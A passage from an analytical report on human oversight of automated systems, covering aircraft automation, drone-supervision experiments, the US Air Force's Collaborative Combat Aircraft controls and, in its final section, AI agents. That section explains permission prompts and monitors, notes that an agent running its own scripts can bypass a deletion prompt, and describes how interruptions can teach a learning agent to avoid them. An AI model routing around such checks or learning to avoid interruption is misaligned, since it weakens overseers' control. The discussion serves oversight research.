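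The comparison is less useful for separating the effects of authority and participation, because Auto GCAS was better on both. The case for authority is stronger, since investigators could trace how MCAS's repeated commands overpowered the crews, and the repair consisted largely of limiting those commands. Participation clearly produced Auto GCAS's 1.5-second budget, but it is harder to say whether it would have saved the MAX. Boeing had test pilots too, and an engineer could have caught the reliance on a single vane by asking what would happen if it failed. Airline pilots might have asked the same question if they had been told about MCAS.

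Other differences could explain part of the result. The F-16 has had computerised flight controls from the beginning, so Auto GCAS had a suitable system to command, whereas Code7700 describes the MAX's flight control computer as little more than a digital autopilot. Researchers worked on Auto GCAS for nearly three decades, while Boeing had customers waiting and a commercial reason to keep the MAX as similar as possible to the aircraft pilots already knew. The functions also served different purposes. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than without it, and it acts only when a crash is seconds away, whereas MCAS could act on an aircraft that was in no danger.

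The two systems were also added at different stages. Auto GCAS was retrofitted to aircraft already in service. MCAS was new to the 737 family, but every MAX had it from the first delivery, and Boeing's engineers had the chance to design the function, its displays and its training together. By that measure, the MAX offered the better opportunity for early design.

Both cases are also famous because of how they turned out, one as a notorious failure and the other as a prize-winning success. Comparing them is almost certain to show differences in how people designed them, but some of those differences may be just as common among the many automatic functions in other aircraft that have never made the news.

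## What supervisory-control experiments show

MCAS and Auto GCAS differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time. Much of their research uses simulated drones and began with the question of how many drones one person can supervise.

### Neglect time and interaction time

A pilot can usually leave a drone alone for a while before it needs help. Researchers call this period the neglect time, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to measure how autonomous a robot is. The interaction time is how long the pilot takes to deal with a drone that needs help, including working out what is wrong. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the word "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. The usual formula for it is

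N = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. After helping the first drone, the pilot has 60 seconds to help others before it needs help again. That is enough time for four more, so one pilot can manage five drones. If a poor display doubles the time each drone needs to 30 seconds, the pilot can manage only three. Engineers could raise the number back to five by building drones that can fly alone for 120 seconds. A better display and a more capable drone can therefore partly substitute for each other.

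Each drone in the example needs 15 seconds of help in every 75, so a pilot with five would be busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the pilot could spend 52.5 seconds of every 75 helping drones, which is enough for only three. A pilot who is also flying a fighter would have less time for them.

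The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't account for several drones needing help at once. If each drone can fly alone for ten minutes and takes 40 seconds to correct, the formula allows 16 drones. But the earlier pilot had two minutes to correct a route, and if just three drones met a radar at once, correcting them would take all of that time.

### Drones that wait for attention

Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

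N = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. If the drones in the first example wait an average of 15 seconds, N falls from five to three, as it would if the interaction time doubled.

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that were attacking air defences. Nine of the 12 had flown aircraft. Everyone did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and the other with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

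| Version | What the operator had |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of each drone's schedule |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Superactive | The timeline, and drones that armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds |

The first three versions differ in the information and advice they give. The fourth changes the operator's authority, because silence now counts as consent.

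People dealt with each drone faster in the active and superactive versions. But problems nobody had noticed caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting, the number of drones that the formula predicted for the busier session fell by 36% in the superactive version, in which the operator had the least to do, and by up to 67% in the others.

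Users of the active version unexpectedly became absorbed in rearranging the schedule to avoid future busy periods, and they failed to notice drones that needed help at that moment. They had the same information as users of the passive version, plus advice, and the advice seems to have distracted them. With only three people per version, one or two easily distracted participants could have caused much of this difference. The broader finding that people overlook drones is better supported, since it appeared in every version.

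*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to show that the original formula gives a lower limit on the largest manageable team, not an upper one. The team could sometimes be bigger, depending on how much the times varied and which robot the person helped first. But most of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured came from real people failing to notice something, which better scheduling cannot fix unless it also directs their attention.

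Results from more realistic settings vary widely. In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, McGuire and Monarrez (2021) report that five of six operators violated airspace when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes a field exercise at US Army urban training sites in which one person commanded a swarm of 100 robots, though the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold.

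The formula assumes that each vehicle needs separate attention. A swarm commander can instead give one order to a whole group, but probably knows much less about each robot than a ScanEagle operator knows about one aircraft. A person may therefore be able to direct many more vehicles than they can watch closely enough to catch each one's mistakes.

### Who chooses the action

A 2019 experiment at Wright State University in Ohio compared two ways of dividing authority between an operator and a teammate at the same control station. Twenty-four participants used several unmanned vehicles to defend a simulated military base, some with a human teammate and others with a software one. In the operator-driven arrangement, a form of supervisory control, the operator directed the teammate's work. In the role-driven arrangement, the operator and teammate each handled the tasks that belonged to their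 own role. Each participant completed four 30-minute trials, using both arrangements in simple and complex missions.

With the role-driven arrangement, teams did better on every performance measure and had a lower workload. The same people tried both arrangements, so differences in skill cannot explain the advantage of fixed roles. The software teams performed about as well as the all-human ones, although people communicated more with human teammates and rated them as more trustworthy and reliable.

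This is good evidence that changing authority can improve performance without a new machine. Whether it improves oversight is less clear. An operator who no longer directs a teammate's work has more time for other tasks, so the team may complete more of them, but the operator may also be slower to notice the teammate's mistakes.

Experiments that include failures suggest that this is a real risk. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if the machine did more of the work at a given stage of the task, or took over later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. For each measure, the analysts calculated a correlation that would be 1 if the measure always rose with more automation and −1 if it always fell:

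| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help until it failed, and then people who had relied on more of it performed worse than those who had relied on less. The correlations for workload and situation awareness were only of borderline statistical significance.

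The trade-off looked sharpest where the machine went from analysing the situation to selecting an action. In six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that designers who expect people to take over should leave them some part in choosing actions. But only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

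Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the ranking method behind the figures can support conclusions about the effects of automation. The method ranks conditions by whether they differed significantly, so a delay of one second can count as much as a delay of a minute. Most of the experiments used students, and professionals might recover better.

Even if the pattern holds, more automation can still be the better choice. Suppose that letting software choose a drone's route raises the share of good outcomes from 90% to 96% when the software works, but lowers it from 80% to 40% when it fails and the pilot has to take over. If all bad outcomes are equally serious, the automation is worth having unless it fails more than about 13% of the time. If a bad outcome after a failure does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, it is worth having only if it fails less than about once in 670 times.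 The designers of a weapon might therefore want a person to choose actions that the designers of a delivery drone could safely leave to software.

People can also contribute by setting goals while software works out the details. In *The impact of human-automation collaboration in decentralized multiple unmanned vehicle control*, operators guided automated planners for a network of vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. Human guidance improved performance by up to 50%, but it did not help with tasks that required precise and rapid calculation. The gain fits the coactive designers' view that a machine able to do a job alone may still do it better with help.

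More recently, Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, tested the effects of having a machine ask for that help. They showed 33 people simulated transport missions in which a drone flew ahead of an unmanned ground vehicle. In one arrangement the vehicle asked the operator to take over in difficult situations, and in the other it made every decision itself. People felt significantly more responsible when the vehicle asked, without a corresponding increase in mental workload. Feeling responsible may encourage people to pay attention, but the experiment doesn't show that they would make better decisions than the vehicle.

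In half of the cases, the drone's view conflicted with the vehicle's own sensors. The conflict made people more likely to intervene, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. Because the drone was ahead of the vehicle, some of its information could be out of date by the time the vehicle arrived, so Andersson and Othman recommend showing the operator how old that information is. Otherwise, an operator with full authority to take over could steer the vehicle around an obstacle that is no longer there.

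### Control stations for a dozen vehicles

Designers of control stations have tried to reduce interaction time by letting one command replace many. The US Air Force Research Laboratory led work on IMPACT, a prototype station for directing air, ground and sea vehicles. The operator calls a "play", such as watching the main gate, by choosing a type of action and a location, and the software works out the other details. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report that a single operator could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

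This shows that the combination of operator, plays and planning software can work, but not how much the interface contributed. Operators might also have managed a dozen vehicles with the same planning software and ordinary menus. To measure the interface's effect, researchers would have to keep the planning software the same and change only how people gave it commands.

IMPACT, a station designed for supervisory control, still needed changes after people tried it. Its Task Manager summarised the priority and status of each task, but operators had to open a task to see important details about its vehicles. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer describe a redesign that brought these details to the top level without removing any functions. They had not yet tested whether the redesign helped.

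An experiment with a simulated robot swarm has a similar limitation. All the participants used the same interface, so the experiment can't show whether the design principles behind it were responsible for the results. For *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) derived ten principles from earlier research and built a tablet interface for guiding 20 simulated robots to a target. The robots could not detect hazards such as a spreading fire, so the operator had to mark the dangerous areas on a map. The 31 participants kept more than half of the robots working in nearly 94% of the tasks, and brought more than half to the target in nearly 67%.

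### Explaining a recommendation

Johnson and colleagues wanted machines to show their reasons and degree of confidence, and agent-transparency experiments test whether this helps. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle, and a software assistant recommended a main plan and an alternative for each mission. The researchers varied how much the assistant explained, in three steps: basic information about the plans, then its reasoning, then its predictions and uncertainty.

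The assistant's main plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. The pilot described earlier similarly knew from a briefing about older missiles that the system had not taken into account. As the explanations became fuller, people made better choices, trusted the assistant more and found it easier to use, with no increase in workload or response time.

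Everyone in this experiment had the same authority to choose between the plans, so the improvement came from the information. But an assistant that is wrong three times in eight gives people good reason to read its explanations. They might stop reading them if it were wrong once in 1,000 missions, the situation that worried Bainbridge.

In another simulation, operators used small drones to watch a wildfire while an assistant told them the level of risk and recommended ways to reduce it. Performance, workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly from when operators worked unaided, perhaps because they could already see most of what the assistant told them. Cummings and Mitchell's active version was worse, since its advice drew attention away from more urgent problems.

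### A new display for warship crews

The US Navy's research after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 is more relevant to retrofits. The Navy started a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which tested a new display alongside the equipment that crews already used. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the result.

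The researchers first studied experienced officers in a simulator with existing equipment. The officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and sometimes remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. The Vincennes crew had also confused climbing with descending. The officers in the simulator also tended to keep their first judgement of an aircraft after new information contradicted it.

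The designers aimed to use data the ship's systems already had and to leave decisions to the officers. One part of the display plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so officers did not have to remember its earlier movements. Another listed the evidence for and against the current judgement of the aircraft, and the assumptions behind that judgement. For example, an officer who considered an aircraft hostile might see that this depended on assuming it was armed.

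In the test, eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, faced crowded peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft. Each team did two scenarios with only its usual displays and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order.

Teams using the new display identified significantly more of the important aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario. By the end the difference was small, probably because the threats had become obvious. The teams were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but they did not issue more warnings.

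About 20% of what the crew said to each other was to clarify something. With the new display, they asked less about speed, height and electronic signals, which it showed. They asked just as often where an aircraft was, because the researchers had not linked the display to the existing map. An officer who selected an aircraft on one screen still had to find it on the other. The crew also asked just as often whether an aircraft had responded to a warning, because the display did not show this.

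These details make the experiment more convincing than the overall scores alone would. The teams asked fewer questions mainly where the display supplied the missing information, whereas trying harder with new equipment should have reduced questions of every kind. The officers had also used the old displays for years and the new one only briefly, so the new display may help more than the test showed.

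The results provide less evidence about the error that prompted the programme, because the researchers reported how often crews defended themselves against threats but not how often they fired at harmless aircraft. A display that helps officers recognise threats sooner could still lead them to fire too quickly at an airliner. Participants rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid such mistakes, which is encouraging, but Morrison and colleagues did not have the resources to test each part of the display separately.

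In a second version, based on the officers' comments, the designers added a linked map and dropped a part that compared each aircraft with known threats, which few people had used as intended. Having experienced officers try the addition let the designers correct its most obvious weakness.

### What these experiments say about timing

TADMUS shows that a crew can do better with a good added display than without one, but not whether it would have done better still if designers had planned the display with the rest of the ship's combat system. None of the other experiments described here varied when the design was done either. They compared interfaces or authority rules that were all finished before the experiment began.

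The experiments are therefore evidence that design quality matters, and both sides of the dispute over timing can use them. Advocates of early design can point out that a poor interface lowers the number of drones a pilot can manage, while those who would wait can cite the IMPACT and TADMUS designers, who learned what to change by watching people use their prototypes.

The experiments are more useful for working out what an existing machine would need before engineers could add a particular improvement:

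| Improvement | What the machine has to provide |
|---|---|
| A timeline in place of a table | The schedule data it already sends |
| The age of a drone's information | The time when the drone recorded it |
| A plot of an aircraft's recent movements | Position and height, which the display can store |
| Selecting an aircraft on two screens at once | A link between the new display and the old map |
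| A 30-second veto | A pause before the action and a command that cancels it |
| Reasons for a recommended plan | A planner that records why it preferred that plan |

The first three are fairly easy to add late if the data are available. The last may be very difficult, as with the earlier planner that stored only a single score. A project with a limited budget might therefore wait to add the timeline until operators have tried the system, but have the planner record its reasons from the start.

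Simulator experiments also leave out the retesting and retraining that can make late changes expensive. The Navy's prototype ran on a personal computer, so the designers could rearrange it without modifying a ship.

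## Fighter pilots directing drones

US Air Force F-22 pilots will use a tablet to direct drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The tablet is a shortcut much like the Navy's personal computer, because engineers can change what it displays without changing the software that runs the fighter. But the Navy tried its display on whole teams, and an F-22 pilot works alone in the cockpit and must also fly the aircraft.

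### The programme in December 2026

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types of drone into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Trevithick reports that the first should enter service around the end of the decade. F-22 pilots are due to direct the drones first, followed by F-35 and F-47 pilots. Defense One reported that the F-47 was expected to fly for the first time in 2028.

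Nobody has settled how many drones each pilot will direct, but past proposals range from three to eight. If each drone needed 10 seconds of attention every two minutes, three drones would take a quarter of the pilot's time and eight would take two-thirds, not counting any time spent on the fighter itself. Two-thirds is close to 70%, the level above which people in earlier studies performed worse.

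The Air Force is buying its drones separately from the software that decides how they carry out their orders. Six companies can supply the software. Three of them are competing in two six-month rounds, and the Air Force expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All six must follow a government-owned architecture, so that one company's software can run on another's drone.

This should make the drones' behaviour fairly easy to change later, but could also make them less predictable. A pilot who has learned how one company's software turns away from a radar may have to relearn this when the Air Force switches to another company's. The 737-300 pilots had similar trouble, and these companies have a commercial reason to make their software behave differently from their competitors'.

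The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, judged partly by their feedback, so suppliers have a financial reason to listen to pilots. But pilots may like software that seldom interrupts them, and they cannot easily tell whether it had nothing to report or failed to report something.

### Who decides to fire

In July 2026, a prototype of the FQ-44 drone fired an AIM-120 missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force promised in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the drones would not use weapons autonomously and that only a human operator would decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests showed that a drone could carry out the firing sequence autonomously within "pilot-defined parameters".

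Both statements can be true, but the parameters determine how much the pilot decides. If a pilot identifies one enemy aircraft and the drone chooses the best moment to fire, the pilot has made the most important judgement. But if a pilot authorises attacks on any hostile aircraft in a 50-kilometre square for the next ten minutes, the drone may fire at something the pilot has never seen. The Air Force could describe either as a human decision, and its announcement does not limit the parameters.

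The interface can affect which kind of order pilots give. If selecting one aircraft takes six taps on the tablet and drawing a square takes two, a pilot in a hurry will be tempted to draw the square.

### What the Air Force adds to an F-22

TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the three main parts of the equipment used in the October 2025 flight. The pilot gave commands on a tablet. Two L3Harris radios, one in each aircraft, carried the data. A computing module in the F-22 called GRACE (Government Reference Architecture Compute Environment) made it easier for engineers to add new programs to the aircraft.

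The F-22 also needed something like the module. The U.S. Air Force's *ACC Federal Laboratory flies combat apps on F-22*, from 2022, explains that fighters of the F-22's generation had been closed to outside software. That year a team flew such software on an F-22 for the first time, running it in a separate enclave on computers already on board. So engineers had to make the old aircraft able to accept new software before a tablet could be added quickly.

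The Air Force's 2026 budget request included $12.2 million for 142 tablets and their cables, or about $86,000 each, according to TWZ's *F-22 Raptors Will Be First To Control ‘Fighter Drone’ Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The tablets would equip almost all of the 143 combat-capable F-22s. HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mods*, which summarizes the same budget line, gives a production time of nine months and a plan to fit 56 aircraft in the first year.

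The F-22's operational flight program is the software that controls its electronics and connects them to its weapons. Jason Clark and Steve Fino, two former Air Force officers working on drone autonomy at Raytheon, told TWZ in 2022 that giving the pilot a tablet was faster and easier than changing this program, especially during testing. This is probably because a changed flight program has to be retested, since a fault in it might affect the radar or the missiles. A fault in a separate tablet is less likely to affect them, although the tablet could still send the drone a wrong order.

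The tablets are also cheap enough to replace. In the same budget, the Air Force asked for $870 million for the drones, about 70 times what it requested for the tablets. If pilots dislike the tablets after two years, the money already spent will be a poor reason to keep them, though habits and training may be harder to discard.

### What a tablet costs a pilot who is alone

Fino admitted that pilots don't want another thing to look at in the cockpit. A fighter flying at 15 kilometres a minute, the speed of the drone in the earlier example, travels a kilometre while its pilot looks down for four seconds.

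The best-known complaint about tablet controls comes from Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, who tried a tablet in a jet. He told a podcast in 2024 that it was "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while thinking "spatially and temporally" about another aircraft. This is one person's impression, and his company sells software that would leave the pilot less to do. But General Atomics had also spent years developing tablet controls, so he was criticising his own company's approach.

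A screen built into the instrument panel would ease the physical problem he describes by letting pilots keep their heads up, but they would still have the mental work of tracking where two aircraft are and where each is going. In a two-seat aircraft, the second person can do some of this. During a 2024 Lockheed Martin trial, a "battle manager" in the back seat of a training jet directed the drones. The F-22 has only one seat, so success in such a trial is weak evidence about how well its pilot could direct drones.

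John Clark, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works development division, said in 2024 that people in the Air Force had many opinions about the right controls but agreed that a tablet might be the fastest way to begin experimenting. He added, "It may not be the end state." His engineers were considering options ranging from the least invasive to a cockpit with no tablet.

Voice control is one alternative. Fino considered it fairly easy because pilots already talk to human wingmen in a small vocabulary set out in a tactics manual, though he expected trouble when an excited pilot strayed from the standard terms. Voice control would let the pilot give orders without using hands or eyes, but the pilot would still need a way to know what the drone was doing and whether it had interpreted the order correctly.

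Another option is a built-in display. Aviation Week's *BAE Systems Exploring Typhoon And CCA Control Concepts* reports that BAE is considering how pilots could direct drones through the wide display planned for the Eurofighter Typhoon. The Typhoon is already in service, so built-in controls can be added without waiting for a new fighter, though they require a deeper and presumably more expensive retrofit than a tablet.

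More capable drones would also reduce the pilot's work. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that software from Shield AI had enabled several of the drones to fly in formation and carry out tactics against distant aircraft. A pilot could then direct a whole formation with one order but, like the commander of the robot swarm, would find it harder to watch each machine.

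### What the flights showed

| Date | Aircraft | What the fighter pilot commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | F-22 and MQ-20 | A specific mission profile |
| Early 2026 | F-22 and MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, waypoints, a patrol and a practice engagement |
| Summer 2026 | Crewed fighters alongside FQ-42 and FQ-44 prototypes | Nothing |
| Early October 2026 | F-22 and one FQ-44 prototype | High-level directives |

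The MQ-20 Avenger is an older General Atomics drone that served as a stand-in for the new ones. General Atomics paid for the first flight while it was competing for the production contract. After General Atomics announced the result, Lockheed Martin said it had "led and orchestrated" the demonstration. It also called the controls "simple and intuitive" but gave no measurements to support this.

Army Recognition describes a wider range of commands in the next flight, which took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to Military Times (2026), such flights are meant to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command. It also reports a separate test in which an FQ-42 prototype followed commands for more than four hours, but that operator was on the ground and did not have to fly another aircraft at the same time.

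In October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of the new drones in flight for the first time. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force describing the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave tactical directives to a single FQ-44. The drone's software worked out how to carry them out, and the drone performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This shows that the software can fly the drone based on a pilot's general orders.

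Engineers evidently recorded data during the flight, since Stassis reports that the Air Force will use it for software integration and further testing. But the published accounts of these flights give no figures for the pilot's workload, the time spent looking at the controls, how well the pilot flew meanwhile, or how often the drone misinterpreted an order. The organisers also did not report deliberately introducing a fault in the drone to see whether the pilot would notice.

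Three successful flights are weak evidence of reliability. If one flight in five went seriously wrong, three in a row would still go well about half the time. The flights also don't show whether a tablet is better than voice control or a built-in display, since pilots would need to do the same task with each. Nearly all the information comes from the Air Force or companies that want to sell it equipment, and they have more reason to announce a success than to report that a pilot was confused.

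At a conference on 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Cropsey said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. He feared that the Air Force would give people more data than they could handle once it had connected all the drones and sensors. He gave no measurements, but his warning is more credible than most official statements about the programme because, as an acquisition officer, he has little to gain by exaggerating its problems.

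Cropsey wants controls as simple as a phone's, with all the complexity hidden. That simplicity is good for giving orders but less suitable for checking the drone's work. People rarely have to correct their phone's information about the world, but the pilot who knows about the older missiles has to correct the drone's estimate, and couldn't if a simplified display hid it.

### Operators as early testers

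The Air Force created the Experimental Operations Unit to work out how to use the drones before they enter service. In June 2025 it expanded the unit from a small detachment to roughly the size of a squadron. The unit has since run an exercise at Edwards with FQ-44 prototypes. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said that on every sortie the person controlling the drone was "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*.

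The Air Force is trying to combine early design with learning from use by having operators try prototypes and pass their experience directly to the developers, who can still change at least the software. The A320's evaluation probably relied on test pilots, and this approach avoids that. But the unit's members will themselves become unusually expert after a year or two, so the Air Force will need to keep bringing in newcomers.

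The Edwards exercise mainly tested how to deploy and sustain the drones away from a main base, so it showed little about how a pilot manages a fighter and a drone together. Members of the unit also took part in the October 2026 flight, which was more relevant to that question.

The Air Force awarded the production contracts in June, four months ahead of schedule and about four months before an F-22 pilot first controlled an FQ-44. By the time of that flight, some decisions were already hard to reverse. If the flight had shown that pilots needed information from a sensor the drone didn't carry, engineers would have had to alter an aircraft already in production. Changing the tablet or the drone's software would have been much easier.

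Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, defended the quick approach by saying that an "85% solution" today is infinitely better than a perfect one that never arrives. Whether he is right depends on what the missing 15% includes. A squadron can improvise if the drones arrive without a good refuelling procedure, but improvising won't help much if a pilot can't see that a drone has misread an order.

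### What happens to trust when the drones are wrong

Pilots can also learn from trials how far to trust a drone. In 2022 Air Combat Command was considering using drones as opponents in training, and Clark thought this would teach pilots that the machines behaved rationally and were safe to fly near. A drone that flies safely can still give bad advice, and *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studied how people respond when it does.

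Twenty-eight people took part in an experiment in an F-16 simulator with a tablet mounted in the cockpit. Half were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and the others had little or no flying experience. Each participant directed four drones against enemy air defences and sorted five radar signals per mission into real targets and decoys. For each signal, the tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a single confidence score. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could open the readings from individual drones to check the score, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

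Everyone flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, in varying order:

| Mission | The tablet's recommendations | Hostile boats to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong at first, then right | Yes |
| 2 | All right | Yes |
| 3 | Right at first, then wrong | No |
| 4 | All wrong | No |

Participants' trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3 and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also followed more of the recommendations and identified more signals correctly in missions 2 and 3. The lower trust is encouraging because it shows that participants didn't simply believe whatever the tablet displayed. But bad recommendations still made their decisions worse, even though participants could check the readings behind them.

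The quick feedback probably helped. A participant who attacked a decoy found out during the mission and could be more careful with the next signal. In a real attack, a pilot might not learn for hours whether the drone had hit a radar or a decoy, and would have less reason to lose trust soon enough.

Scielzo and Lin also concluded that accuracy at the start of a mission set the level of trust, and that later changes in accuracy made little difference. If so, a drone that works well for ten minutes and then develops a fault could be more dangerous than one that is unreliable from the beginning. Their evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. They compared trust scores for whole missions, which could hide a fall near the end. Mission 3 was also easier than mission 2 because it had no hostile boats, which may have kept trust up after the recommendations went wrong. The paper's text and table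 also give different sequences of recommendations for missions 3 and 4. Comparing each person's trust just before and just after the change in accuracy would have been a better test.

The study is less informative about Cropsey's concern. The researchers added the hostile boats to increase workload, but found a link between higher workload and worse performance in only one of the four missions. They suspect the boats weren't demanding enough. The pilots were 50 years old on average, so they may not resemble the people who will direct the drones in combat. CAE USA, the training company that employs both researchers, funded the work. Every participant used the same tablet, so the results cannot show whether another interface would have helped them catch the errors.

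### A display designed with fighter pilots

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes an interface, designed at the German Aerospace Center, for directing several drones from a future fighter. A planning system proposes what each drone should do. The pilot monitors the current plan, chooses between alternatives when something goes wrong, and can adapt a proposal. Fighter pilots helped the designers work out which properties of a plan matter and how to arrange them in levels of detail.

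The top level shows the mission's expected success as a percentage. The second level shows two more percentages, for how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how much risk it carries. The third level has icons for factors such as timing, use of resources and danger to the drones. An icon is grey if all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. These three levels are always visible. A pilot who wants to know why the timing icon is red can select it to see each drone's schedule.

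In the designers' example, eight drones are flying to attack an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The current plan now meets 60% of the objectives at 80% risk, and its expected success drops to 40%. The planning system offers two alternatives. The pilot can compare their icons side by side and see both sets of routes on one map.

The lower levels matter because the top figure could mislead. Ernst and colleagues say only that the two percentages below combine to produce it, but the example fits a simple average of 60% for the objectives and 20% for safety. Such an average would give 50% both to a plan that met every objective but was certain to lose the drones and to a plan that kept the drones safe but achieved nothing. A pilot who could see only the top figure could not tell these plans apart.

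This design avoids the fault of the earlier route planner that stored a single score, but it does less for the pilot who knows about the older missiles. Ernst and colleagues want pilots to be able to enter preferences, such as accepting more risk for a better chance of success, but the missiles' range is a fact. If the planning system has the wrong range, the percentages and colours may be wrong for every plan. The pilot would need a way to correct the range and have the system recalculate all the plans.

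The designers' next step is to have fighter pilots evaluate the interface. In earlier simulator studies, airline and drone pilots using the same style of display identified abnormal conditions accurately. Those pilots were monitoring the condition of aircraft, which is simpler than choosing between plans of attack while flying a fighter.

The F-47's designers could build in a display like this instead of fitting it onto a tablet. But Defense One reported in November 2025 that production of the F-47 was already under way, so the designers may be settling much of the cockpit before any squadron has used a tablet in service. They can still learn from the F-22 trials, so the F-22's retrofit could improve the F-47's built-in displays.

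## AI agents: oversight in the design or around the finished model

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can act as well as write. A person gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program, and it plans the steps, opens files, runs code and changes its plan when something fails. Companies can update the software around the model for every user within hours, so late changes cost far less than they would for a cockpit or a missile battery. Changing the model itself is harder because developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules line by line, and they cannot be sure how far the effects of new training will extend.

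### What early and late mean for an agent

The developer decides early what behaviour to train into the model. Whoever builds the agent also chooses its architecture, including the tools it can use, the records it keeps, and whether it must pause between planning and acting. Once the model is finished, people can still add permission prompts, which make the agent wait for approval before certain actions. They can also add monitors, which watch the agent's actions and raise an alarm or block them, or set up procedures for someone to review the work afterwards.

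As with the drone controls, whether a measure is early or late depends on whose product it is. A start-up that builds a coding agent on another company's model can plan its permission prompts from the first day but usually cannot retrain the model. A hospital that buys the agent may control only its settings and the staff who supervise it.

Oversight measures added later also depend on the architecture. A prompt before every deletion works only if all deletions pass through a point where the program can pause. If the agent can write and run its own scripts, some deletions may bypass that point. Where the architecture allows it, people can extend such measures over time. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI's October 2026 account of its monitoring, describes coverage that the company extended after deployment.

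### How a stop button can change what an agent learns

The effect of a stop button depends on how the agent learns, even though the button looks like the simplest thing to add late. Orseau and Armstrong showed this in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a theoretical paper from 2016. They considered reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn the most reward.

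In their example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions have changed the task it is learning.

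Whether this happens depends on one term in the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. When the agent has acted, received a reward r and arrived in a new state s′, Sarsa updates the estimate like this:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

Q-learning uses a slightly different rule:

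Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (highest Q(s′, b) for any action b)]

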